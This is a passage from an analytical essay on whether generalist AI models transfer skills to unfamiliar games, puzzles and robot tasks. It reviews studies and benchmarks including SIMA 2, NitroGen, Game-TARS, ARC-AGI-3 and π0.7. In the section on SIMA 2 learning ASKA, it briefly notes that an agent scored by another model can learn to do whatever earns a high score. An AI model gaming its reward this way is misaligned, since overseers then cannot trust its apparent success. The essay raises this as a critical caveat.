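Self-play at noughts and crosses, poker and haggling produced a gain of ten points in mathematics, but the three large gains were all in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The other two models had already had such training and gained 2 points or less. Self-play may therefore have taught the base models mainly to work through a question before answering, which other kinds of training also teach. The game results fit this explanation. Across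 six games, the base model's win rate was 18.7% and the game-trained model's was 59.5%, but an ordinary model tuned to follow instructions reached 57.6%.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea with pictures. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes in images and text, to choose moves in the arcade game Snake. Then they tested it on illustrated mathematics and geometry questions and on CLEVR+, which tests arithmetic about scenes of coloured blocks. They also trained several variants to see what affected the results, and compared them with MM-Eureka, which other researchers had trained on mathematics from the same base model.

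| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | CLEVR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| Snake, with rewards for correct moves | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% |
| Snake, with random moves marked as correct | 47.5% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| Snake, without advice on how to reason | 48.0% | 50.1% | 80.4% |
| Snake, copying the correct moves | 38.0% | 32.1% | 71.5% |
| Mathematics (MM-Eureka) | 50.1% | 28.4% | 79.3% |

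Adding a second game, in which the model judged how far an object had turned, raised the mathematics score to 50.6%. So the gain in mathematics was at most 3 points, and part of it may not have come from the game. The Snake prompts included advice written by another language model, such as calculating distances along the grid to find the nearest apple. Without that advice, Snake raised the mathematics score by 0.3 points instead of 1.7.

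The gain of almost 28 points on CLEVR+ did not depend on the advice. But MM-Eureka, which trained on mathematics and no games, gained 24 points on the same test. Since such different training produced similar gains, the base model probably had a weakness on that test that many kinds of practice would fix.

### Format, length or reasoning?

Sceptics have a simpler explanation for all these gains. A model can reach the right answer but be marked wrong because the answer isn't where the scoring program expects it, and training of any kind might fix that. Training might also make the model write longer answers, which leave more room for intermediate steps.

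The random-move version of Snake is good evidence that format is not the whole explanation. The model trained on it practised the same output format as the successful model, but its average over the three kinds of test barely changed. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports similar checks on a model trained to solve logic problems. Rewarding correct answers improved the model on other tests, but rewarding the right format or giving rewards at random did not.

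*GameSmith* (2026), a later study of self-play, tested four models with a different control. It trained them on game records with all the reasoning deleted, leaving only the final moves. The models then scored lower than before training, one by 17 points and the others by 35 to 40. Learning to state a move in the right format was clearly not enough to improve them. But this control also taught the models to answer without thinking, so the benefit of games could still come mostly from a habit of thinking first.

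The evidence on whether longer answers explain the gains is mixed. In one analysis by Liu and colleagues, answers stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters while scores on reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%, so length can't explain that gain. When they left out a technique that stabilises training, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its scores fell. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was not enough by itself. Its method taught Qwen3-4B-Base to compare ranked moves from a search procedure, which raised its average in mathematics from 24.1% to 36.6% and its win rate in unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%. But answers grew during training in *Play to Generalize*, and to 5,600 tokens in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, so some of the gains there may come from the added length.

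Even if the gains are real, they need not come from anything special about games. *GameSmith* also compared the *SPIRAL* method with training on material other than games. On logical reasoning, the four models scored as follows:

| Model | Before training | *SPIRAL* | Training without games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.9% | 85.5% | 84.1% |
| Second model | 78.1% | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| Third model | 70.0% | 76.5% | 93.9% |
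| Fourth model | 86.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% |

Training on games improved all four models, but training without games did about as well on one and better on the other three. This is most likely because many kinds of reasoning practice teach models habits, such as taking cases one at a time, that they can use elsewhere. A collection of fully separate competences could not produce this transfer between distant tasks. The largest gains, though, were in models that had not yet acquired those habits.

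### When mathematical training helps other abilities

Developers often use mathematics to train reasoning because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) took more than 20 openly available models that did well in mathematics and tested them on other tasks, including science questions, programming, planning and conversation. The gains in mathematics carried over to other areas in some models but not in others.

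For comparison, Xie and colleagues tested six other models made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by further training on reasoning, largely in mathematics. The original model scored 45.7% on college-level questions from six disciplines. One of the six scored 46.4%, and the other five scored between 38.5% and 42.3%. On a broad set of tests of visual ability, the four models with complete results scored 0.6 to 5 points lower than the original, while the model trained on Snake and the rotation game scored 0.2 points lower.

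Whether skills transfer depends partly on the method of training. Copying correct moves in Snake made the model almost 10 points worse at mathematics, while reinforcement learning on the same game data made it slightly better. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, a model trained on written-out proofs learned to solve that kind of problem but did not improve at anything else. Copying did help Qwen3-4B-Base, giving it more than half of the gain it got from self-play. Still, when a model trained by imitation, as Gato entirely was, fails to transfer its skills, the training method may be as much the cause as the tasks.

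### What robots gain from language, and what language loses

Training on web images and text greatly helps robots. O'Neill and colleagues trained a version of RT-2-X with 5 billion weights on robot data alone, and compared it with the same network trained on web data beforehand. On tasks recorded on another robot's arm, web training raised the success rate from 0% to 48.7%. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it raised the rate from 1% to 47%.

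Training on computer games can also help robots. Choi and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on 259 hours of people playing games, then fine-tuned it on robot data. On LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, it succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, compared with 84.8% for the same model without game training. Most of the gain was on the longest jobs, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. Adding more than 1,000 hours of gameplay labelled by the generalist network lowered the LIBERO score to 92.2% but raised success at robot navigation from 75.3% to 83.3%. On a real arm, game training raised success from 70% to 80%, only three more successes in 30 attempts.

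Training on one skill can also destroy another. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a vision-language model only on robot movements cut its score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about what a picture contains, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the near-zero score suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and doesn't show that it could no longer recognise objects. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a standard robot-trained model lost the ability to converse coherently even when it received only text.

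The damage can also be selective. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA, a 7-billion-weight robot model, with the vision-language model it came from. OpenVLA had become much worse at recognising things such as traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols, but was as good as before with colours. Robot instructions often mention colours and rarely mention the weather, so the model apparently kept the abilities that its new training still used.

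This forgetting results from training on one thing after another, and training on both together might prevent it. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that joint training on robot movements and vision-language data avoided the severe forgetting that robot data alone caused, but in *TwinBrainVLA*, mixing equal amounts of the two during fine-tuning did not prevent it. The Xiaomi team mixed its data during a longer first stage of training and included questions about images from the robots' own recordings. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

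Other researchers change the model less. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes rewriting robot movements as ordinary language, so that the new data resembles what the model already knows and training only needs to adjust its weights slightly. In more than 800 trials on real robots, the resulting model could still use its general knowledge and follow instructions in several languages. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes repairing the model after robot training by merging its weights with those of the original model, which needs no further training.

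These methods show that one network can hold both abilities, but the switch with 600 specialists could do that too. Evidence that keeping language also improves control is harder to find. *LangForce* offers some, since its method preserved the model's ability to converse and raised average success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. But the method makes the robot's movements depend more strongly on the wording of the instruction, which could improve control whether or not the model can still converse.

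## Tests on unfamiliar games and puzzles

Most of the joint-training experiments measured how practising one task affected a network's performance on another task it also practised. A held-out game is one the system has never practised, so the switch with 600 specialists would fail this test. A system that does well must be using something it learned elsewhere, which is more impressive the less the new game resembles the old ones.

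### New levels, new games and new kinds of game

Researchers describe a game as "unseen" in at least three different situations:

- A new level keeps the rules, controls and goal of a known game but changes the layout or the starting point.
- A new game of a known type has its own look, menus and rules, but relies on familiar activities such as gathering wood or fighting.
- A new kind of game shares so little with the training games that the player first has to find out what the goal is.

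These correspond roughly to Chollet's local, broad and extreme generalization. A system that succeeds at new levels of a game may still fail at new games. Luo and colleagues point out that a different game can change what an action means and what the player is trying to achieve, as well as how the screen looks. In *IPR-1*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) give the example of the "up" key, which moves the character in some games and tilts the camera in others. A network that has learned to press "up" to climb may have to unlearn the habit.

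There is good evidence that networks can handle new levels. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games and tested it on 30 tasks in ten games. Some of those games have fixed layouts, which the network may have seen in the videos, and others generate a new layout for every attempt. The network did about equally well on both kinds, so it was not just replaying memorised routes. However, with only five attempts per task, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

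### SIMA 2 in games it had not practised

The best-documented test on new games of a known type comes from Google DeepMind. *SIMA 2* (2025), by the company's SIMA Team, describes an agent made from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Gemini model. The agent receives the screen image and writes text, which ordinary software turns into key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal data.

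Most of the agent's training data came from recordings of people playing games, paired with written instructions. In one setup, one person watched and gave orders while another carried them out. The team added a smaller set of recordings for which a larger Gemini model had written reasoning and dialogue. During the imitation stage, they also mixed in some of Gemini's original training material so that the model would not lose what it had already learned. They finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results could be checked.

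SIMA 2's training covered three research simulators and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim. On tasks in these environments, it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, its 2024 predecessor, and came close to experienced human players. It was still clearly weak at combat and gathering resources.

The team measured performance on two games kept out of training, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA is a survival game about building a Viking village, on sale in an early version since June 2024. The Minecraft test had 50 tasks, such as mining coal or fighting zombies, each from 15 different starting conditions. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two of the 50 tasks, digging up dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed 26. A task could count as completed without reliable success, so the 26 are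 not necessarily dependable skills.

To put the scores in context, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft, and gave them written notes on the controls and basic rules. On their first attempts, these players succeeded in about 32% of 25 sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 sampled Minecraft tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person meeting the game for the first time, but warns against a direct comparison because people often failed by running out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly.

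For the human comparison, the researchers used only people's first attempts, because after two or three tasks the players had learned how the game worked and no longer counted as newcomers. This is a reasonable way to compare first encounters, but it leaves out the ability to learn, which is what Chollet's definition measures. People get much better at ASKA within a few tasks, while SIMA 2 has a short memory and its weights do not change during play.

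Neither game was completely unfamiliar. ASKA is a survival game about Vikings, as is Valheim, one of the training games, and the team acknowledges that ASKA requires many of the same broad skills as the training games. Minecraft looks quite different from them, but the web has many guides to it, and Gemini had learned a lot about it from text and pictures. The team chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could act on that knowledge.

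Two other tests were more ambitious but produced no success rates. In one, SIMA 2 played the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story game in which the player cleans a planet with a suction device, as a person gave it instructions. Its training games had no similar device, but it used the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" to work out that it had to hold down the left mouse button to operate it. In the other, the team placed SIMA 2 in photorealistic scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, and it could find its way to objects that users named.

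### Knowledge of games and control of a keyboard

Gemini models knew about games but played them poorly without gameplay training. The team put considerable effort into writing suitable prompts for the training-game tasks, but Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. SIMA 1 had plenty of gameplay training, but its vocabulary was limited to the words in its recordings. SIMA 2 had both gameplay training and Gemini's general knowledge, and it did best in new games, although it differs from SIMA 1 in other ways too.

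Some of the demonstrations combine the two kinds of learning. SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, even though all its gameplay instructions were in English. It interpreted pictures of an axe and a tree as an instruction to chop down a tree. When a user asked it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it walked to the red one. Knowledge of tomatoes came from Gemini and walking to houses came from the gameplay data, so this is compositional generalization across two very different sources of training. However, these are selected examples, and the team reports no failure rate for them.

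The gameplay training had a cost. The team compared SIMA 2 with the original Flash-Lite on three tests unrelated to games, and reported each change as a percentage of the original score:

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

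A model that originally got 60% on the mathematics test would have dropped to about 51% by the end. *SIMA 2* describes the losses as minor, but losing a fifth of the science score is more than minor. The losses are still far smaller than the collapse in some robot models after training only on movements, so mixing in the original material probably helped a good deal.

### Learning a new game through practice

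The SIMA Team tried to have its agent, SIMA 2, improve at a new game, ASKA, by playing it, without any demonstrations. One Gemini model suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched videos of the attempts and scored each from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold for success. The team then trained the agent further on the scored attempts to produce its next version.

In a simpler version of the experiment, the tasks stayed the same from round to round. The original agent reached the threshold on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it did so on all of them, and its average score passed that of people with hours of experience in ASKA. These results are striking, but the model that scored the final attempts also provided the training signal. An agent trained this way can learn to do whatever earns a high score, including things that a human player would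 not count as success.

Another result is less open to this objection. After the full procedure, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, a person guided the agent through the tools and buildings that players unlock in sequence in ASKA. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. It had also learned to use the game's crafting menu, which differs from those in the training games and which SIMA 2 had at first struggled with.

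The team then had the agent practise in city scenes generated by Genie 3, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural scenes. It improved on most of the new tasks, such as finding a red mushroom. The agent had therefore learned more than the layout of particular streets, though nearly all the tasks involved finding and approaching things.

Magne and colleagues measured the benefit of earlier training more directly. Their network, NitroGen, learned from online gameplay videos that show a picture of the player's gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. A separate network identified the pressed buttons from the picture, with 96% accuracy in tests, and the team then covered the picture so that NitroGen could not read the buttons from it. This let the team train NitroGen on a huge number of recordings without paying anyone to play.

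For the test, the team removed one game from the training data, trained NitroGen on the rest, and then fine-tuned it on a limited amount of play from the missing game. A second network with the same design started from random weights and received the same data and computing for that game. Reed and colleagues had done much the same with Gato and its four held-out tasks, but NitroGen had far more games to draw on. The team tried two held-out games:

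| Held-out game | Tasks | Relative gain from earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Dungeon game seen from above | All, averaged over different amounts of data | 10% |
| 3D action role-playing game | All, averaged over different amounts of data | 25% |
| The same game, with 30 hours of data | Combat | 52% |
| The same game, with 30 hours of data | Finding the way | 25% |
| The same game, with 30 hours of data | Tasks specific to this game | 5% |

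The gain of "up to 52%" in the paper's summary is the best of these results, and it is a relative gain, not a rise of 52 percentage points. NitroGen's earlier training helped with both games, whereas Gato's pretraining made it slower to learn boxing.

The pattern of gains suggests that NitroGen learned what many games have in common. Action role-playing games make up about a third of its training hours, and fighting and walking work in similar ways in most of them. Games like the dungeon game are rarer in the data, and earlier training helped less there. It barely helped with the features that made the new role-playing game different from others. The dataset is also less varied than its total of 1,000 games suggests, because fifteen games supply more than 1,000 hours each and together account for over a third of the footage.

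NitroGen is a narrow test of what a network can learn from games, because it reacts to a single image. It cannot follow instructions or plan far ahead, and Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving it earlier images as well. Its results reflect quick reactions more than the ability to work out how a game works.

### Does training on more games help with new ones?

If training builds general ability, a network trained on more games should do better at games it has never played. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a collection of about 1,000 games, mostly old console titles. They set aside 50 games and trained versions of their system on samples of different sizes from the rest, keeping the mix of physical and causal rules balanced. They then tested each version on the 50 held-out games without first training it on them.

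The IPR system has two main parts. A vision-language model with 8 billion weights proposes several short sequences of actions, and a second network predicts what each would lead to. The system then carries out the most promising one. The model chooses from a shared set of codes that stand for kinds of movement, and a separate component translates each code into the controls of the particular game. The model therefore has less to learn about what each key does, which is part of what makes a new game hard for a person.

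The versions had three aims: staying alive, reaching as many new situations as possible, and achieving the game's own goal. On all three, results for the unseen games improved steadily as the number of training games grew, and the first additions helped most. The collection needed only four minutes of human play per game, or about 67 hours in total, compared with NitroGen's 40,000 hours.

We would expect this result if training leads to generality, but a collection of narrow competences could also produce it. A better version of the switch could send each new game to the specialist whose game is most similar. The closest match may be poor with ten specialists but will often be good with 1,000, so this switch would also improve on unseen games as its makers added specialists, and the early additions would probably help most. A large collection of old console games may well contain sequels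 and close imitations, which would make good matches easier to find.

Zhang and colleagues grouped games by their main physical principle, such as gravity, trained on one group at a time, and tested on games from the same group and from others. Transfer was usually better within a group, which suggests that similarity between games matters, though there were exceptions. Games that share gravity can look completely different, so the system was relying on more than visual similarity. The shared movement codes helped less than one might expect. In a test with ten games left out of training, they gave slightly better predictions than raw key presses on two measures of error and slightly worse ones on a third.

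*Game-TARS* (2025) describes a larger model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The model was trained on more than 500 games and over 20,000 hours of play, along with captions, questions about images, programming and ordinary computer use. Like SIMA 2, it acts through the keyboard and mouse, so its developers did not have to design a new set of actions for each game.

The ByteDance team tested the model on four browser games that were not in its training data: a race, a jumping game, the endless runner Temple Run and a flying game. It beat human beginners in the jumping and flying games and came close to them overall. The team reported the model's best result from at least five attempts. This is a lenient standard, because a player who clears a level in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of clearing it at least once in five. The human figures were also best scores, which makes the comparison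 fairer, but the games paused while the model was working and did not pause for people.

It also did well on most maps of ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, where it outscored GPT-5 and two other general models from 2025. Doom was not in its training data, but the 500 games it was trained on covered a wide range of popular genres, so this was a new game of a familiar type.

Another experiment compared versions of the model that wrote out their reasoning before every move, only at important moments, or never. Reasoning before every move raised the score in the number puzzle 2048 from 445 to 986. In Doom it cut the score from 13.2 to 7.2, partly because the model sometimes wrongly concluded that it had already reached its goal and stopped. Reasoning only at important moments scored 924 in 2048 and 11.5 in Doom. Because games differ in how much reasoning helps, a model that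 plays many of them has to judge when to reason, while a specialist's designers can decide this in advance.

### Generalists against specialists

A network that can play hundreds of games is more useful than a specialist only if it plays well enough. Several teams have used the same collection of more than 800 Minecraft tasks, which makes it possible to compare their agents. All the agents had trained on Minecraft, so the comparison doesn't show how well they play games they hadn't trained on.

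Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameWAM*, describe an agent that learned Minecraft without first training on a wide range of other games. They report an average success rate of 46.6%, against 42.5% for Game-TARS, which looks like a win for the specialist. But the figures they use for Game-TARS belong to a version that its makers had trained only on games, for comparison with other open models. *Game-TARS* also gives results for its main small version, whose training included images, text and computer use:

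| Agent | Exploring and handling objects | Crafting and menus | Combat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHA, trained for Minecraft | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| GameWAM | 47.5% | 60.0% | 32.2% | 46.6% |
| Game-TARS, trained only on games | 50.4% | 39.1% | 38.1% | 42.5% |
| Game-TARS, main small version | 72.0% | 55.4% | 66.1% | 64.5% |

The best generalist beats the specialist overall, and by a wide margin in combat, but the specialist is still slightly better at crafting and menus. GameWAM also needed fewer actions per success in every category. The teams ran their own tests, so small differences in the table mean little.

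The ByteDance team's results suggest that training on other games produced some of the advantage. Success in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65% when the team added 200 billion tokens of data from other games, and to 72% when it also added images, text and computer use. Each addition also made the training longer, so the gains could have come from the variety of data, the extra training or both.

Better training on one game can also make up for a lack of variety. GameWAM learned to predict future images of the game as well as the player's next actions, which the mask in Gato's loss had prevented. On a smaller set of Minecraft tasks, it succeeded in 50.7% of attempts, compared with 35.7% for a version trained to predict actions alone. This gain is much larger than the one the earlier open version of Gato got from the same idea. GameWAM does not generate future images when it plays, so the benefit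 must come from what the network learned by predicting them during training. The result supports LeCun's view that prediction matters, but only for play in a familiar game.

General models without game training do worse. Zhang and colleagues tested players on 200 games from their collection, using a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. At achieving the games' goals, GPT-5 scored 0.37, their own system 0.49, and the best network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning 0.61. At staying alive, their system scored highest, at only 0.25. Practice at the games helped more than broad knowledge in this comparison, though GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and later models may do much better.

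### Games without instructions

All the games discussed so far resemble others that people have made for entertainment, and most of the tests included instructions for the agent. ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series that grew out of Chollet's paper, comes closest to a new kind of game. Its environments are small interactive games with no instructions in words. According to Luo and colleagues, a player has to discover how each game works, infer the goal, and decide how to act.

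A person who meets such a game might press a few keys to see what moves, notice that a door opens after touching a coloured square, and guess that the aim is to get through the door. Each step depends on an experiment the player has to think of. Facts from the web and well-practised moves help little.

People solve 100% of the environments, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation that runs the test. AI models could do almost nothing when it appeared in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, first gave the best score as 0.37%, and a revision in April raised it to 0.50%. The foundation's later reports, *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), show how quickly that changed:

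| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The last two scores come from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions. The foundation uses its standard harness for every company's model, so it treats 62.7%, the score with that harness, as the figure to compare with others. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text and images that it can take into account at one time.

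Memory could matter so much because it determines whether a model can still use what it learned earlier in a game. For example, a model might find out early on that red squares are deadly. If the harness later drops the oldest observations to make room, the model may have to learn this again, perhaps by losing. If the harness instead keeps a good summary, a model with the same weights can use the discovery for the rest of the game.

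The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026) usefully points out that the 37-point gap is not progress over time, but its headline overstates the harness's role in the score. If the harness only manages context, the model still has to discover the rules and goals, which the switch with 600 specialists could not do with any amount of memory. Even the lower score is therefore strong evidence that the model is not purely a collection of narrow competences.

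The gap also makes low scores harder to interpret. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because its harness prevents it from using it. The untuned Gemini models that succeeded in 3.2% and 7.0% of game tasks had to write out exact key presses and mouse movements, while the newer Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft by writing programs instead. These models are too different for a clean comparison, but they illustrate why a result should be credited to a model and its harness together.

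How much credit the higher score deserves depends on what the designers put into the harness. Software that summarises any long task is part of a general system, which uses it as a person uses a notebook. If engineers adjusted the software to the puzzles in the test, they would be supplying part of the solution, which would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's formula. OpenAI said Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but this is true only when the model runs with OpenAI's own features. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

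The increase from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months raises a similar question about training. Chollet wanted test tasks to be new to both the system and its developers. The foundation does not publish the environments behind these scores, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them, but since March every company has known what sort of game to expect. A developer could build thousands of small games without instructions and train a model on them. It is not possible to tell from the scores whether anyone did. For a model trained this way, ARC-AGI-3 would be a new game of a known type, and a high score would be evidence of broad rather than extreme generalization.

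## Tests on unfamiliar robot tasks, homes and machines

A robot can face more kinds of novelty than a game-playing agent can. The task, the room or the arm that the network controls may be new. In 2026 several companies claimed success with all three, mostly in tests they ran themselves. The best-documented system is π0.7, a vision-language-action model that the American start-up Physical Intelligence announced in April.

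### From camera images to movement

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a network of about 5 billion weights in two parts. The larger part, with 4 billion weights, began as Gemma 3, a Google vision-language model that had already learned from images and text. The smaller part, with 860 million weights, produces the movements. Together they control a robot as follows:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply the current view and images from the last few seconds. The network also receives the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt.
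2. The larger part processes all this into lists of numbers that represent the scene and the instruction.
3. The smaller part starts with 50 steps of random movement. It corrects them in five rounds, using the larger part's numbers each time, until they form a usable motion.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, then switches to a new plan based on newer images.

Most of the company's robots take 50 steps per second, so each plan covers one second, and the robot carries out the first 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of it. Gato instead output each joint value as a separate token from 1,024 bins.

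Like Gato, π0.7 learns by imitating recordings. Training looks for the weights θ that achieve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

Here a is the next stretch of movement in a recording, o is the recent images and joint positions, and C is the prompt. The expectation E is an average over all the recordings. In words, the recorded movement should become as probable as possible, given the situation and the prompt. (The actual training procedure optimises an approximation to this.)

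π0.7 differs from its predecessors mainly in its prompt. The earlier models received a short description of the task, such as "clean the kitchen". The new prompt can also include the current step, the length of the recording, a score for its quality from 1 to 5, and labels marking mistakes. It can also include goal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later.

The labels let the company train on poor recordings, including failures and attempts by its earlier models. Suppose half the recordings of shirt folding are neat and half are clumsy. A network given only the prompt "fold the shirt" will tend to learn something in between. If the prompt also includes the quality score, the network can learn the two ways of folding separately. At test time, the researchers ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a duration near the fast end of the recordings.

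They can also exaggerate the effect of these labels. In each round of corrections, the network calculates one correction with the labels and one without, and applies

$$g = g_{\text{with}} + \beta\,(g_{\text{with}} - g_{\text{without}})$$

The team set β between 1.3 and 2.2. If the labels change a correction from 8 to 10 millimetres, a β of 1.3 makes it 10 + 1.3 × 2 = 12.6 millimetres.

The goal images come from a second network, adapted from an image generator, with 14 billion weights. It takes the camera images and the current step and draws the scene as it should look when the step is complete. A third network, with the same design as π0.7, can divide a job into steps. The complete system therefore consists of several models, although one set of weights produces all the movements.

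### One network against tuned specialists

Physical Intelligence had previously used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for espresso, box assembly and laundry. Ai and colleagues found that a single model, π0.7, succeeded about as often as the specialists and completed more boxes and more of the hardest laundry items per hour. It also performed nearly as well as separately fine-tuned models at jobs such as slicing a zucchini, making a peanut butter sandwich and replacing a bin bag.

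This is a better result than Gato's on Atari or the Toyota network's before fine-tuning, since π0.7 lost little or no performance by sharing its weights. But its training data included recordings of the specialists at work, so it learned partly from them. When the team left out all recordings made by earlier models, performance fell on every job in the comparison. It also fell when they kept the recordings but removed the labels.

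The comparison shows that one network can hold many specialist skills at nearly full strength, as the switch with 600 specialists could too.

### New kitchens and awkward instructions

The team tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 14 scenarios, a robot received three to six instructions in a row for jobs such as tidying, opening furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed a clearly larger share of the instructions than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6.

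A new kitchen mostly tests whether familiar skills still work in new surroundings, which Chollet calls local generalization. The instructions may also have been familiar. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data, they had trouble judging how new an instruction was, so they deliberately wrote some odd ones, such as asking for the object a person would use to eat soup. All the models did well on plainly worded requests, but π0.7 did much better than the others on the odd ones, and goal images improved its performance further.

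Another test checked whether the models could follow an instruction that contradicted their training. In the training recordings, a robot clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for the rubbish to go in the tub and the dishes in the bin. The older models struggled because they had learned to clear a dirty table the usual way, whatever the instruction was. π0.7 could often do as asked.

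The researchers also had robot recordings of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave, but none of food being moved back. π0.7 needed the goal images to succeed at the return task. The image generator had learned from the web what food in a fridge looks like, so it could draw the result even though no robot recording showed it. This is useful transfer from images to movement, but part of it took place outside the network that moves the arm.

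### Folding a shirt with a different robot

Physical Intelligence had collected most of its laundry-folding data on a pair of light arms. It then tested whether π0.7 could fold a shirt with two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. The training data included other tasks done with these arms, but no folding.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same job by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of practice on its robots and knew how to fold shirts with the light arms, but had never folded one with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up.

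| | Success rate | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with goal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Experienced operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

With only 30 human attempts, the result of one attempt changes the human success rate by about three percentage points, so the test can't detect a small difference between people and π0.7. The people were also operating a clumsy machine, and anyone who can fold a shirt by hand would do better than either they or π0.7 did.

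Still, π0.7 can't have replayed its training recordings. Operators of the light arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the UR5e better. In an easier test, it put a shirt in a bag with a single UR5e arm, although in the recordings one arm held the bag open while the other put the shirt in.

This is a fairly clear case of compositional generalization. The network had been trained on folding and on the UR5e, and had to combine the two. In 2023, O'Neill and colleagues found similar transfer between robot arms, but with simpler movements than folding cloth.

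### The sweet potato and the air fryer

π0.7 could also do some short jobs for which the company had deliberately collected no recordings, such as spinning a desk fan, wiping headphones and scooping rice into a cooker. Longer jobs were harder. In the best-known example, the researchers asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer.

According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot made some false starts and completed only part of the job with that instruction alone. It did much better when a person talked it through the job with commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team then used the instructions from several coaching sessions to train the network that divides jobs into steps. After that, the robot could do the job about as well without coaching as it had with it. Nobody had to demonstrate the movements by remote control.

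Physical Intelligence searched for a long time to find out where π0.7 had learned about air fryers. It found two of its own recordings from a home, one labeled as pushing the basket into an air fryer and the other as putting the basket on the counter. It also found material in DROID, an open collection of recordings from a Franka robot arm. The company considered all of these "quite different" from what its robot did in the test.

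The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees. In the DROID clip, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, a task structurally very close to loading a sweet potato. The Decoder compares this to contamination in language models, where a model may only be recalling a test item because that item or a close copy was in its training data.

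Ai and colleagues anticipated the objection. They concede that nobody can be certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data, and that π0.7 may mainly be "remixing" what it learned elsewhere. But they argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalization. They add that the consequences for a user are similar either way, because a prompt can replace collecting data for each new job.

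Both sides are partly right. Recall of movements alone can't explain the success. The Franka arm and the company's mobile robot have different bodies and cameras, so copying the recorded joint positions would not have put the potato in the right place. But the clip could have supplied details the coach left out, such as which part of the appliance slides open and where the food goes.

The coach also supplied the order of the steps, which is much of what makes the job new. π0.7 had to match each command to an unfamiliar appliance and find a movement that worked. The result is good evidence that it can combine a known movement with a barely known object, but not that it can work out a new job on its own, because it failed without a coach.

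I'd also question the claim that the difference hardly matters in practice.

π0.7 can work for a user whose job resembles something in its training data. If its success depends on such a resemblance, though, it won't work for other jobs, and someone with an unusual job can't tell in advance whether the data contains a match.

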